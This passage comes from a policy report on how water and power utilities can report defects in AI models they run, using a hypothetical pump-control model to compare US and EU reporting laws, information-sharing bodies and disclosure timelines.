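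Water utilities are more likely to receive information from Gold Eagle than to send it. WaterISAC is taking part and will pass on anything useful to the sector, according to its notice to members, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). Members can also apply to join directly. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* quotes Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, who thinks this could help small operators that lack the resources to find vulnerabilities themselves.

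Katie Moussouris, a veteran of vulnerability disclosure who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC does not have the funding for enough analysts to handle a program this large. Without more money, reports could sit for weeks or months. Even after an analyst gets to a report, Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix flaws, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

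### Two organisations called AI-ISAC

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. It would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats, including vulnerabilities in AI models, and brief the government, which could then alert infrastructure operators.

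The latest detailed public account of the center dates from February 3, 2026. Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said that a "pre-decisional memo" was still moving through government and that there was no timeline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still weighing how much of the center industry should lead. The center does not seem to have launched publicly by early December, so operators can't count on sending reports there.

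A private organisation that launched in Florida in October 2025 is also called AI-ISAC. It is not the federal center, and joining it does not count as reporting to the government. A utility that finds a form under that name should check who runs it, who will see the report and whether it covers defects that don't involve an attacker.

Federal discussion still focuses on attacks rather than defects, such as a pump model that fails in frost. On November 12, 2026, a US AI task force discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters.

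### What 12 reporting systems accept

Longpre and colleagues developed FLARE-AI, the open-source form described earlier, after comparing 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Five of the 12 systems are of little use to a water utility. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which runs two of the five, accept reports only about their own products, and Mozilla's program is a bug bounty for generative AI. The other seven accept reports about any AI system.

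| System | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Number of fields | Shares or coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA (the form surveyed) | Security incidents | No | 28–45 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | No | 53 | Yes |
| AVID, a vulnerability database | Vulnerabilities and hazards | No | 13–19 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Yes | 19 | No |
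| AIAAIC, an incident repository | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | No | 10 | No |
| OECD monitor | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | No | 29 | Yes |

Staff at the first utility rejected the bad advice, so the frost report describes a hazard that has harmed nobody. Four of the seven systems would accept it, but only one of the four, the OECD's, shares reports with other organisations. The systems best placed to pass on a warning mostly exclude the kind of defect operators are most likely to notice.

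Of the 12 systems, only CERT/CC, the AI Incident Database and Anthropic's program allow anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues think unclear rules on anonymity and disclosure may make researchers hesitate. CISA's entry in the table seems to conflict with its acceptance of anonymous vulnerability reports, but the survey covered only one of the agency's forms. Operators therefore have to check the rules for the particular form they plan to use.

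Eight of the systems coordinate with other organisations in some way, but no shared machine-readable standard seems to support this. Someone whose report concerns several developers often has to enter much the same information in several forms. If the reporter gives up after the first form, the other developers may never hear of the problem.

Reports may also lack version details. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, for example through a website or inside another company's product. They also need the location, because laws differ. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to free text. In the pump case, a report could therefore reach the right developer without showing whether the site runs the original model or the compressed copy.

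The survey is the best available overview of these systems, but it did not study industrial plants. It consulted people from AI developers, universities, safety organisations, incident databases, bug bounty companies and similar groups. The list includes CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE but no utility or ISAC, so operators might have asked for different things, such as a field for water temperature or a way to confine a warning to their own sector.

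### How FLARE-AI routes a report

FLARE-AI is meant to connect the existing systems so that one report can reach several of them. After the opening questions, which separate harm from hazard and misuse from accident, a frost report would go through these steps:

1. The utility describes the problem and names the affected system. Only six fields are compulsory, though a detailed report can use up to 30.
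2. The form produces a report in JSON-LD, a format that lets software recognise what each field means.
3. The utility can download the report and stop there. By default, FLARE-AI does not store it or require the sender's identity.
4. If the report names a specific model, the software adds the relevant developers, security teams, coordinators and incident databases to a list of suggested recipients.
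5. The utility chooses from the list, and FLARE-AI sends the report through each recipient's software interface or official email address.

FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, so there is no collection of unfixed flaws to steal. But it also cannot detect when two utilities report the same defect, so a recipient would have to make that connection.

Routing depends on recognising the model, and Longpre and colleagues designed the system mainly for general-purpose AI. Its partners include OpenAI, Google, MITRE and the OECD, and several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. The partners do not include a sector ISAC, and a small maker of pump software is unlikely to be on the list. Because the code is open, a sector body could add itself and its members' suppliers. But Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread along an AI supply chain,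 such as those a fine-tuned model inherits from its base model.

A body that receives a report may also decline to act on it. CERT/CC, for example, could receive the frost report through FLARE-AI and decide that it describes no vulnerability. A shared form saves the sender work and makes reports easier to compare, but the recipients still have to agree to handle this kind of defect.

### Routes outside the United States

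A Dutch water company that also ran version 4.2 could take the spoofing report to the Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre, one of the agencies that wrote the July 2026 disclosure guide with CISA. The other foreign partners were the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre and JPCERT/CC, a Japanese coordination center. The guide concerns security vulnerabilities, so these agencies' work on it doesn't show that they would accept a report about frost.

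The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a better match for the frost report. It accepts hazards as well as incidents, shares reports and allows public disclosure. This makes it a good place to record a defect, and researchers could use the record to see which problems recur in different countries. It is a poor way to warn plants quickly, because an engineer at another utility would see the entry only by looking for it. The Dutch company should leave out anything that reveals how its plant operates, since it can't restrict a public record to pump operators.

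The company could send the same facts to its own sector's contacts and ask them to alert WaterISAC. That would be slower than a direct international channel, but the warning would still reach operators.

### A dedicated AI body or the sector ISACs?

The argument for a dedicated body is that the same model can be used in more than one sector. If a developer also sold the model in version 4.2 for cooling pumps at power stations, neither WaterISAC nor the E-ISAC would receive reports from every site. Pooling the counts from 40 sites gave a 52% chance of detecting a 50% rise in false alarms within six weeks. With 80 sites, and a limit that gives about the same risk of a mistaken alert, the chance rises to about 87%. This assumes that the sites are independent and that a false alarm means the same thing in both sectors.

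A dedicated body could also bring in AI developers, who know the training data but may not belong to any plant's sector. A report covered in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) recommends making AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. That would give developers a formal place in the system. But the report focuses on protecting models and data centers from cyberthreats, which would not by itself help a plant whose model gives bad advice.

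The strongest argument against a new organisation is that existing ISACs can share across sectors without one. The IT-ISAC argues that trusted processes are already in place and that nothing prevents the government from using them now to share what it knows about AI threats. WaterISAC and the E-ISAC could exchange fingerprints and alarm counts, and the larger sample would give the same statistical power as it would in a new organisation. They would first need to collect the same data in the same way, and there is currently no agreed form for this.

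The case for the sector ISACs is based on local knowledge and trust. An AI specialist may notice that a model behaves oddly below 2 °C, but a pump engineer knows how soon a closed valve will wreck the pump and whether it is safe to switch off the model. The IT-ISAC similarly argues that each sector's nuances affect both security threats and their remedies. Aviation and nuclear power also built their near-miss systems around a single industry. Using the sector ISACs would also give a small utility one fewer organisation to join and monitor.

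Security is another argument against centralisation. Moussouris warns that a large collection of unpatched vulnerabilities is a "juicy target", and so would be a central register of which model each plant runs. Separate ISACs would limit what a single break-in could reveal.

The IT-ISAC's broader argument is weaker for defects. The IT-ISAC compares AI to phishing and malware, and notes that nobody has created a separate ISAC for each tool attackers use. But the model in the pump case is a component that utilities bought, and the same component can fail in several sectors without an attacker. The best reply to the case for sector bodies is therefore that local knowledge cannot reveal a shared cause when half the evidence is in another sector.

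For most operators, the sector ISAC still looks like the better place to start, because it can warn the people who run the same equipment. In the pump case, all 40 known sites are in one sector. Matching reports across sectors needs much less than a full new ISAC. A small central team could receive only the fingerprint, a short description of the fault and the number of affected sites, then tell two ISACs when their reports match. The ISACs would keep the plants' names and handle the warnings. This proposed arrangement would work only if enough suppliers provided usable fingerprints and lineage records.

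Either arrangement also needs permission to handle defects that nobody can exploit. The AI Action Plan, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, says the federal AI-ISAC's purpose is to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence". If the center's eventual rules follow that wording closely, the center could reject the frost report, which CISA's playbook also excludes.

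## Legal duties to report and legal protection for those who share

Even if a sector body will take the frost report, the utility's lawyers will ask who must report, to whom, and what protects a firm that shares voluntarily. A firm can be legally required to tell a government agency about an attack but not to warn the plant next door. It can also be free to warn that plant but have no protection if the supplier sues.

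Two versions of the pump case can be used to compare the rules. In the frost case, cold water triggers the bad advice. In the attack case, an intruder on the plant's network triggers the same advice in July by sending version 4.2 a false temperature. Both times, a technician follows the advice, the pump burns out, and part of the town has no water for six hours. Because the damage is the same, any difference in legal treatment is due to the attacker.

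### What the 2015 Act protects

The main US law on voluntary sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called "CISA 2015", not to be confused with the agency CISA). It removes some legal risks from sharing "cyber threat indicators", which describe a threat or vulnerability, and "defensive measures", which detect or reduce one. It creates no duty to share, and no duty to warn others or act after receiving a warning (6 U.S.C. § 1505).

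| Legal risk | What the Act provides | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss claims against a private entity for sharing or receiving the information | It covers the act of sharing, not the burnt-out pump or the outage |
| Antitrust | Private firms may exchange the information and help one another respond | No price-fixing, boycotts or exchange of customer lists |
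| Public-records requests | Federal, state and local disclosure laws do not apply to the information | Other records about the same event may still be open |
| Regulators | Governments may not use the information to regulate or penalise lawful activity | It may inform new cybersecurity rules |
| Trade secrets and privilege | Sending the information to the federal government waives neither | Existing contracts between firms stay in force |

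Many water utilities belong to local governments. Local governments generally cannot use the liability protection, but DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) explains that those providing utility services can, because the Act counts them as private entities. The public-records exemption probably matters even more to them, since anyone can ask a city for its emails.

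The ban on exchanging customer lists complicates warnings when products share a model. If the pump supplier and a competitor both bought the developer's model, the Act would let them discuss a weakness in it but would not protect them if they swapped lists of the utilities that run it, even though those lists would show whom to warn. Each supplier can warn its own customers, or a neutral coordinator could probably hold both lists without showing either supplier the other's.

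The sender must also share for a cybersecurity purpose and remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. If it shares with the federal government, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) email address, web form or automated feed to keep the liability protection. Section 1504 of the U.S. Code makes an exception for a company that tells its own federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat. DHS and the Department of Justice treat each transmission as a separate act of sharing, so WaterISAC has to meet these conditions again when it forwards a utility's report.

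### Whether a model error counts

Whether these protections cover a model error depends on a chain of terms in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024):

1. A cyber threat indicator can describe a security vulnerability, including "anomalous activity that appears to indicate" one.
2. A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control.
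3. A security control protects an information system against an "unauthorized effort" to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability.
4. Information systems include industrial control systems.

A report of the attack case clearly fits. The frost report fails at the third step, because nobody made an unauthorized effort and the bad advice did not help anyone get past a control meant to stop such an effort. This is true even if the advice also defeated an interlock that keeps pumps from running against closed valves, since that interlock guards against accidents. The definitions of "threat" and "incident" do not cover the frost report either, because a threat is an action that may result in an unauthorized effort, and an incident puts a system at risk "without lawful authority".

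The Act protects more sharing while the cause of a problem is unknown. In a DHS and DOJ example that closely resembles the pump case, several companies report that a particular industrial controller responds in an irregular and potentially harmful way under specific conditions. An ISAC may warn companies about this under the Act if the pattern appears to reflect a security vulnerability. A utility that honestly suspects tampering can therefore send an early alert with protection. Once its engineers have shown that cold water alone explains the advice, a follow-up message with the diagnosis is probably unprotected, even though it is more useful to other plants.

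The guidance does not have the force of law, and a court could read the definitions more narrowly or more broadly. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he thinks one could argue that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he would like Congress to update them. His example is distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. Adding those attacks to the definitions would not change whether the law covers the frost report.

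### Sharing without the Act

Sharing outside the Act is not unlawful in itself, but the Act doesn't protect it, so a utility has to consider each risk under ordinary law.

The antitrust risk from the frost report is low, because no one can infer prices or business plans from the temperature at which a model fails. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and their reasoning applies at least as well to a report about valves. A more realistic risk is that the supplier sues, claiming that a false warning hurt its sales. An alert that gives counts, conditions and a fingerprint is easier to defend than one that calls the product dangerous.

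Public-records requests may be the hardest problem for a city-owned utility. If the frost report falls outside the Act, a journalist, a competitor or an attacker could request it, and whether they received it would depend on the state's exemptions for infrastructure. The utility can limit the harm by leaving site details out of the message, which it should do anyway.

A separate federal program, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, protects critical infrastructure information that companies voluntarily submit to the government. Nobody may use a submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the submitter's consent, a protection DHS and DOJ list as unique to the program. But the program does not prevent a lawsuit over the act of sharing, and it does not cover a warning sent directly to another utility. The definition of protected information covers operational problems only if they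 relate to interference with infrastructure by an attack or "other similar conduct", so it is doubtful that a problem caused by frost would qualify.

### The repeated lapses of the 2015 Act

The Act's original authority expired on September 30, 2025. Congress has since extended it for short periods through government funding bills, with one extension running to September 30, 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that the next extension would run to December 11. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two gaps in coverage during this period.

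*Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that House members introduced another funding bill that would extend the Act on December 8, 2026, three days before its latest expiry date. The bill would fund the government through March 19, so the uncertainty will soon return even if it passes.

A longer renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul is expected to lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027. A coalition of 35 industry groups has asked for an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*).

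If the Act lapses, its expiry clause still protects actions taken while it was in force, so a utility with an urgent warning on December 10 should send it. From December 12, the utility's lawyers would need to check whether Congress had renewed the Act. One of the Senate bills would have covered the 2025 gap retroactively, but firms cannot count on similar coverage for another lapse.

### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

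Operators also need a place to discuss problems with officials before they have a report to send. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) brought them together with agencies such as the FBI and CISA. The Trump administration ended it abruptly in March 2025. CyberScoop reported that Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association later told Congress that CIPAC's liability protections had been critical to open dialogue.

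Its replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which CISA unveiled on June 30, 2026. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* describes four types of council, which cover single sectors, cross-sector threats, industries and regions. Executive Gov reports an initial term of two years. In September, CISA was still setting up the structure, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026).

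DHS exempted ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires advisory bodies to open their meetings and records to the public. Successive secretaries had also exempted CIPAC since it began, according to a 2024 CISA notice, although CyberScoop presents the treatment of transparency laws as a key difference between the two bodies. The exemption lets a utility describe a problem in a closed meeting, but it does not make anyone immune from lawsuits.

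ANCHOR-CI suits the frost report better than the 2015 Act in one respect, because DHS justified the exemption by the sensitivity of assessing "security and operational risks", and a pump model that fails in cold water is an operational risk. A water council could discuss the failure and recommend a common reporting form. But the councils exist to advise DHS, so a utility that needs to warn 39 others this week should still use WaterISAC.

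### CIRCIA and the wait for a final rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will make some voluntary reports mandatory. Covered operators will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA's April 2024 draft rule would cover water systems serving more than 3,300 people, but the agency missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. The final rule went to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the final rule takes effect, CIRCIA imposes no duty to report, and water utilities' incident reports to CISA are voluntary.

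Once the rule is in force, the attack case would probably require a report, because an intruder seriously disrupted an industrial process. The frost case would not, because CIRCIA builds on the same definition of "incident" as the 2015 Act, which requires that something happen without lawful authority. CIRCIA also excludes events that only threatened to cause harm, so an attack that staff stopped before it affected the system may not require a report either.

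CISA's new reporting form has the same focus. Mascellino writes that users of the form, released on November 9, state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. A technician reporting a frost defect could not tick any of these.

Compulsory reports will have their own protections under CIRCIA, so these do not depend on whether Congress renews the 2015 Act. CustomsMobile's copy of the statute includes exemptions from federal and state disclosure laws, protects trade secrets and has a section on liability. The protections cover reports to the government, so a utility would need to consider separately what it may tell its peers.

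### Reporting by power companies

Power companies already have reporting duties that depend on effects rather than causes. Suppose the developer also sold the model in version 4.2 for cooling pumps at power stations.

If an intruder manipulates an AI system used in operational technology, the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation may apply. A company must notify the E-ISAC and CISA within one hour of determining that someone has compromised or disrupted a covered system. For an attempted compromise, it has until the end of the next calendar day. The standards define a cyber security incident as a malicious act or suspicious event, so the duty to report no longer applies once staff know that the problem has a non-malicious cause, such as frost.

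The Department of Energy has a separate form for electric emergencies, DOE-417, and some of its triggers depend on the size of the disturbance. An uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts or more of customer load for at least 15 minutes requires a report within an hour, whether the cause is an intruder, a storm or a model. A frost defect could therefore require a report if it caused a loss of that size and duration, but neither set of rules would require one if the defect only wore out the cooling pumps.

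Water utilities have a roughly equivalent duty under federal drinking-water rules, which require them to notify the public within 24 hours of an emergency that could seriously harm health through short-term exposure. That duty could apply in both versions of the pump case if the pressure drops and contaminated water seeps into the pipes. But the notice would be an instruction to residents to boil their water, and other utilities couldn't learn from it which model to check.

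A single cyber incident at a utility can also require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). By contrast, most of these forms exclude the frost case.

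### Three reporting laws in the European Union

European law covers more failures without an attacker, though it splits the duties between the operator and the supplier.

NIS2, a 2022 directive on the security of essential services, applies to operators, including drinking-water companies of medium size or larger. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services that depend on network and information systems. The definition does not require an attacker. The operator must report an incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable damage to others. It must send an early warning to the national authority or response team within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning must state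 whether the operator suspects a malicious act, which implies that some reportable incidents have other causes.

NIS2 works through national laws, which governments had to pass by October 2024. Several were late, and Germany's law took effect only in December 2025, so a water company has to check its own country's version.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the manufacturer of a product with digital elements, which in the pump case is the supplier. Its reporting duty has been in force since September 11, 2026, and covers products already on the market. If the supplier learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in version 4.2, it must send the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team an early warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available. The supplier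 must also inform affected users, which is one of the few duties in these laws that could bring a warning to the other utilities.

The supplier's duty to report starts when it becomes aware of the exploitation. The Cyber Resilience Act does not oblige the utility to tell the supplier, so the duty may not start if the utility stays silent. Reporting is voluntary for a weakness that nobody has exploited, such as the one in the spoofing report. Suppliers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, but the frost case probably requires no report because frost does not weaken the product's ability to protect data or functions.

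The AI Act comes closest to treating a model defect as a problem in its own right. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. "Serious incident" includes a malfunction, with no attacker, that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
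- serious harm to property or the environment;
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

A provider generally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A six-hour outage is serious but probably not irreversible, so the pump supplier would more likely have 15 days, and would have to report only if the ruined pump counts as serious harm to property.

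The model also has to be high-risk. AI systems in the water supply qualify if they serve as safety components, and the law's introductory text gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A version of the pump model that only saves electricity might not qualify, even though its advice can wreck the same pump.

Some of the AI Act's most useful duties apply before an incident. An operator that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers health or safety must tell the supplier and the authorities, and stop using it. A supplier that finds its system does not meet the law's requirements must correct it and, where applicable, inform the operators that use it. If one utility reported the frost defect, these duties could lead the supplier to warn the other 39, even if no attack or damage had occurred.

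These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this group of high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest, so the duties probably do not bind the pump supplier yet. Suppliers should confirm the date in the current text of the law.

### The pump case under each law

In the last column of the table, the frost defect appears but staff reject the advice, as happened at the first utility.

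| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Attack case | Frost case | Frost defect, no damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 Act (US) | Yes, until December 11 unless extended | No duty; protects sharing | No duty; probably no protection once the cause is known | Same as the frost case |
| CIRCIA (US) | No | Operator reports within 72 hours | No duty | No duty |
| Electricity rules (US), for a power company | Yes | Operator reports within one hour if a covered system is compromised | Duty only if the outage is large enough | No duty |
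| NIS2 (EU) | Yes, through national laws | Operator sends early warning within 24 hours if the disruption is severe | Same as the attack case | Voluntary |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Yes, for reporting | Supplier sends early warning within 24 hours and informs users | Probably no duty | No duty |
| AI Act (EU), for a high-risk system | Probably not yet | Supplier reports within 15 days if the harm is serious | Same as the attack case | Operator tells supplier and authorities if health or safety is at risk |

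None of the rules in the table requires the utility to warn other utilities directly. A warning is most useful in the situation in the last column, when there is still time to protect the other sites. As of December 2026, giving a warning in that situation is probably voluntary on both sides of the Atlantic.

In the EU, NIS2 provides that notifying does not in itself increase an operator's liability and that a voluntary notification brings no additional obligations. Like CIRCIA's protections, these apply to reports made to authorities, so a European utility that writes to its peers has to rely on ordinary competition and liability law.

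### Does legal protection increase sharing?

Industry groups and US officials argue that without legal protection, companies will share less. Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, describes official concern that the government knows too little about mounting threats, which could worsen if the 2015 Act expires. Their argument has four premises:

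1. Companies have useful warnings that they are not sharing.
2. Fear of legal consequences is an important reason.
3. The protection covers the information in question.
4. Companies trust that the protection will be there when they need it.

The first premise is plausible, and Three Mile Island shows how much an unsent warning can matter. The third premise does not hold for the frost report, so renewing the 2015 Act in its present form would do little for reports of model defects that involve no attacker. The Act's repeated lapses weaken the fourth premise, although the expiry clause should reassure lawyers who know about it.

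The second premise faces an objection from economics. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn showed that firms have an incentive to free-ride, benefiting from what others share while contributing nothing. The sender spends time on a warning, but other firms get most of the benefit.

In a simple model, a firm shares a warning only if its own benefit, *s*, exceeds its costs. These are the staff cost, *k*, and, unless the firm has full legal protection, the expected legal cost, *L*. Protection therefore changes the decision only when *s* lies between *k* and *k* + *L*. Suppose the alert takes $2,000 of staff time and carries a 1% risk of a $500,000 legal bill, so *k* is $2,000 and *L* is $5,000. If replies from other utilities would be worth $4,000 to the sender, it shares only with protection. If they would be worth only $1,000, it does not share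 even with protection, even if the warning would save each of the other 39 sites $3,000, or $117,000 in total.

The first utility to find a defect may well have a low *s*, since it already knows to ignore the advice. But it may need other customers' support to get the supplier to act, and utilities that expect to need warnings have reason to keep the exchange going. Water utilities also mostly serve separate areas, so they lose no customers by helping one another.

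The limited evidence suggests that legal protection alone does not produce much sharing. Hardly any participants in CISA's automated program shared indicators with the agency in 2017, although the 2015 Act was fully in force. This is strong evidence about one channel, but companies may have preferred to share through ISACs, where the Act also protected them. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing while the Act lacked a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share or sharing more. This is weak evidence, because the gaps in the Act's protection were short, many firms probably expected a renewal, and Daniel's members are used to sharing.

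The industry groups' testimony deserves some weight because they know what their lawyers advise, but they would benefit from immunity whether or not it led to more warnings. It seems most likely that legal protection removes an obstacle for cautious firms and newcomers, while established members share for other reasons.

An ISAC could address free riding more directly through reciprocity, by giving its fullest analysis to members that report their alarm counts, including counts of zero. Federal agencies could not rely on the 2015 Act to do the same, because section 1507 of the U.S. Code bars reading the Act as permission to withhold indicators from firms that contribute none. Urgent safety warnings should still go to every affected site, because towns depend even on plants that never report.

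The Federal Aviation Administration gives pilots a personal incentive to report. It generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA's system within ten days and meets certain other conditions. The 2015 Act, by contrast, protects only the act of sharing. A water regulator could make a similar offer to a utility that promptly reports a dangerous model error, but the offer would have to exclude reckless conduct and leave injured customers free to sue.

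## When to tell whom if plants cannot update quickly

Because the law mostly leaves warnings between plants voluntary, the utility and the supplier have to agree on the timing themselves. In software security they would usually agree on an embargo, a period in which those who know of a defect do not make it public. An embargo typically ends when a patch is ready, on the assumption that most users will soon install it. Plants often can't install patches that quickly, so a timetable designed for office software may leave operators running a dangerous model for months.

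### The stages of coordinated disclosure

The stages below come from software security. There is no agreed order for disclosing defects in models, so applying these stages to the pump case is a proposal.

1. The utility reports the problem to the supplier, with its fingerprint and the readings that produced the bad advice. In their July 2026 guide, CISA and its partners recommend keeping such reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. A pump engineer will probably phone customer support anyway, so that desk needs to know where to send the report.
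2. The supplier acknowledges the report, ideally within two to three business days.
3. It validates the report by reproducing the behaviour and judging how serious it is. It should not assume that customers have followed its earlier advice on securing the product.
4. It searches for other affected products. For version 4.2, these include compressed copies and anything else that contains the same developer's model.
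5. It develops a fix and lets the reporter check that it works. If the supplier has promised guidance by a certain date, it should keep to that date even between scheduled releases.
6. It notifies operators and, as in the CISA process, gives them time to apply protection before publication where possible.
7. The supplier, the reporter and the coordinator publish simultaneously.

CISA and its partners don't prescribe a length for the embargo. A supplier can set a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation. If the fix needs more testing, the supplier should adjust the embargo with the reporter. CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the weakness independently, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

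If a supplier does not respond or refuses a reasonable timetable, CISA may disclose the vulnerability as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the supplier, whether or not a patch is available. The agency also considers the danger to public safety, which in a plant often favours a shorter embargo, and the time customers need to test and install a patch, which often favours a longer one.

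The July guide also discourages silent fixes, in which a supplier repairs a vulnerability without mentioning it in the release notes. Users are far less likely to install such a fix, since an operator who reads "minor improvements" has no reason to bring forward an outage. A silent fix to a hosted model reaches everyone at once, but operators still won't know which of the model's earlier recommendations to distrust.

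### Testing, certification and maintenance windows

*AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery* (Agarwal) describes how a fix for a shared component usually reaches a plant. The component's developers release a new version, and the supplier builds it into its own product. Someone then has to check that the product still meets safety and technical standards, and the operator waits for a maintenance window, sometimes with a site visit. Most utilities cannot rebuild a product they bought, so they can't skip the supplier's step.

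Certification can add further delay. If an assessor approved one exact version of a product, changing the model may mean repeating some of the assessment. Operators also have good reason to test a patch themselves. The industrial security company Claroty warns in *Value of Gold Eagle Vulnerability Clearinghouse is Coordination* that patches can cause cascading failures in operational technology, and notes that the White House announcement of Gold Eagle did not cover patch testing or turnaround times.

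Measurements of the delay are mostly old. SecurityWeek reported that, in cases from 2015 and 2016, suppliers took an average of 150 days to patch vulnerabilities in industrial operator screens. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) tracked more than 100,000 internet-reachable industrial devices and found that fewer than 30% had been patched within 60 days of disclosure. These devices may have less careful owners than average, but they also need patches most urgently.

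### Two fixes that were public before the warnings

In 2026, software engineer Abhinav Agarwal used AI-assisted review to find nine vulnerabilities in two open-source components, libIEC61850 and DCMTK. libIEC61850 handles communication inside electrical substations. DCMTK, which handles medical images, is not OT, but hospitals have similar trouble updating equipment. The dates come from Agarwal (2026), *libIEC61850*, and Agarwal (2026), *OFFIS DCMTK*.

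| | libIEC61850 | DCMTK |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the maintainers | May 7 | May 11 |
| First fix in the public code | May 8 | May 12 |
| Last fix in the public code | May 8 | May 29 |
| CISA advisory | July 23 | June 30 |
| Numbered release with the fixes | July 23 | None when the advisory appeared |
| First fix to advisory | 76 days | 49 days |

The maintainers fixed the flaws quickly, but the warnings followed 11 and seven weeks later. In the meantime, anyone could see the fixes in the public code, but operators had no notice that the changes mattered for security. Even after the DCMTK advisory, the only fixed version hospitals could adopt was a snapshot of the source code. The Linux distribution Debian (2026) dated its patch for one of the flaws July 7, six weeks after the developers' fix.

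Neither advisory reported an attack, but this kind of gap can be dangerous. Agarwal cites a patch that the software company Ivanti shipped in February 2025 in what looked like a routine release. The security firm Mandiant concluded that a group linked to China had probably studied the patch, and by mid-March the group was breaking into devices, weeks before the advisory came out. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) describes fixing first and explaining later as the dominant pattern across software ecosystems.

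Agarwal suggests an interim advisory whenever a fix has to become public before a release is ready. The advisory would name the component, the affected versions and the status of the fix. This seems right for the substation case, because Agarwal advised sites that couldn't update to restrict access to the service and disable unneeded file functions. Neither step required new software, so operators could have taken both in May.

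Agarwal published working exploit code for libIEC61850 on the same day as the release and the advisory, after giving CISA and the maintainers 20 days' notice. A substation that needed a month to schedule an outage was therefore exposed to anyone who downloaded the code. Withholding the code would have done operators little harm, since they could follow the advice without it.

Both cases come from one reporter and involve ordinary programming errors. They show that the delay can come after the fix, but not how often it does. A defect in a model might take much longer to fix.

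### What operators can do without a patch

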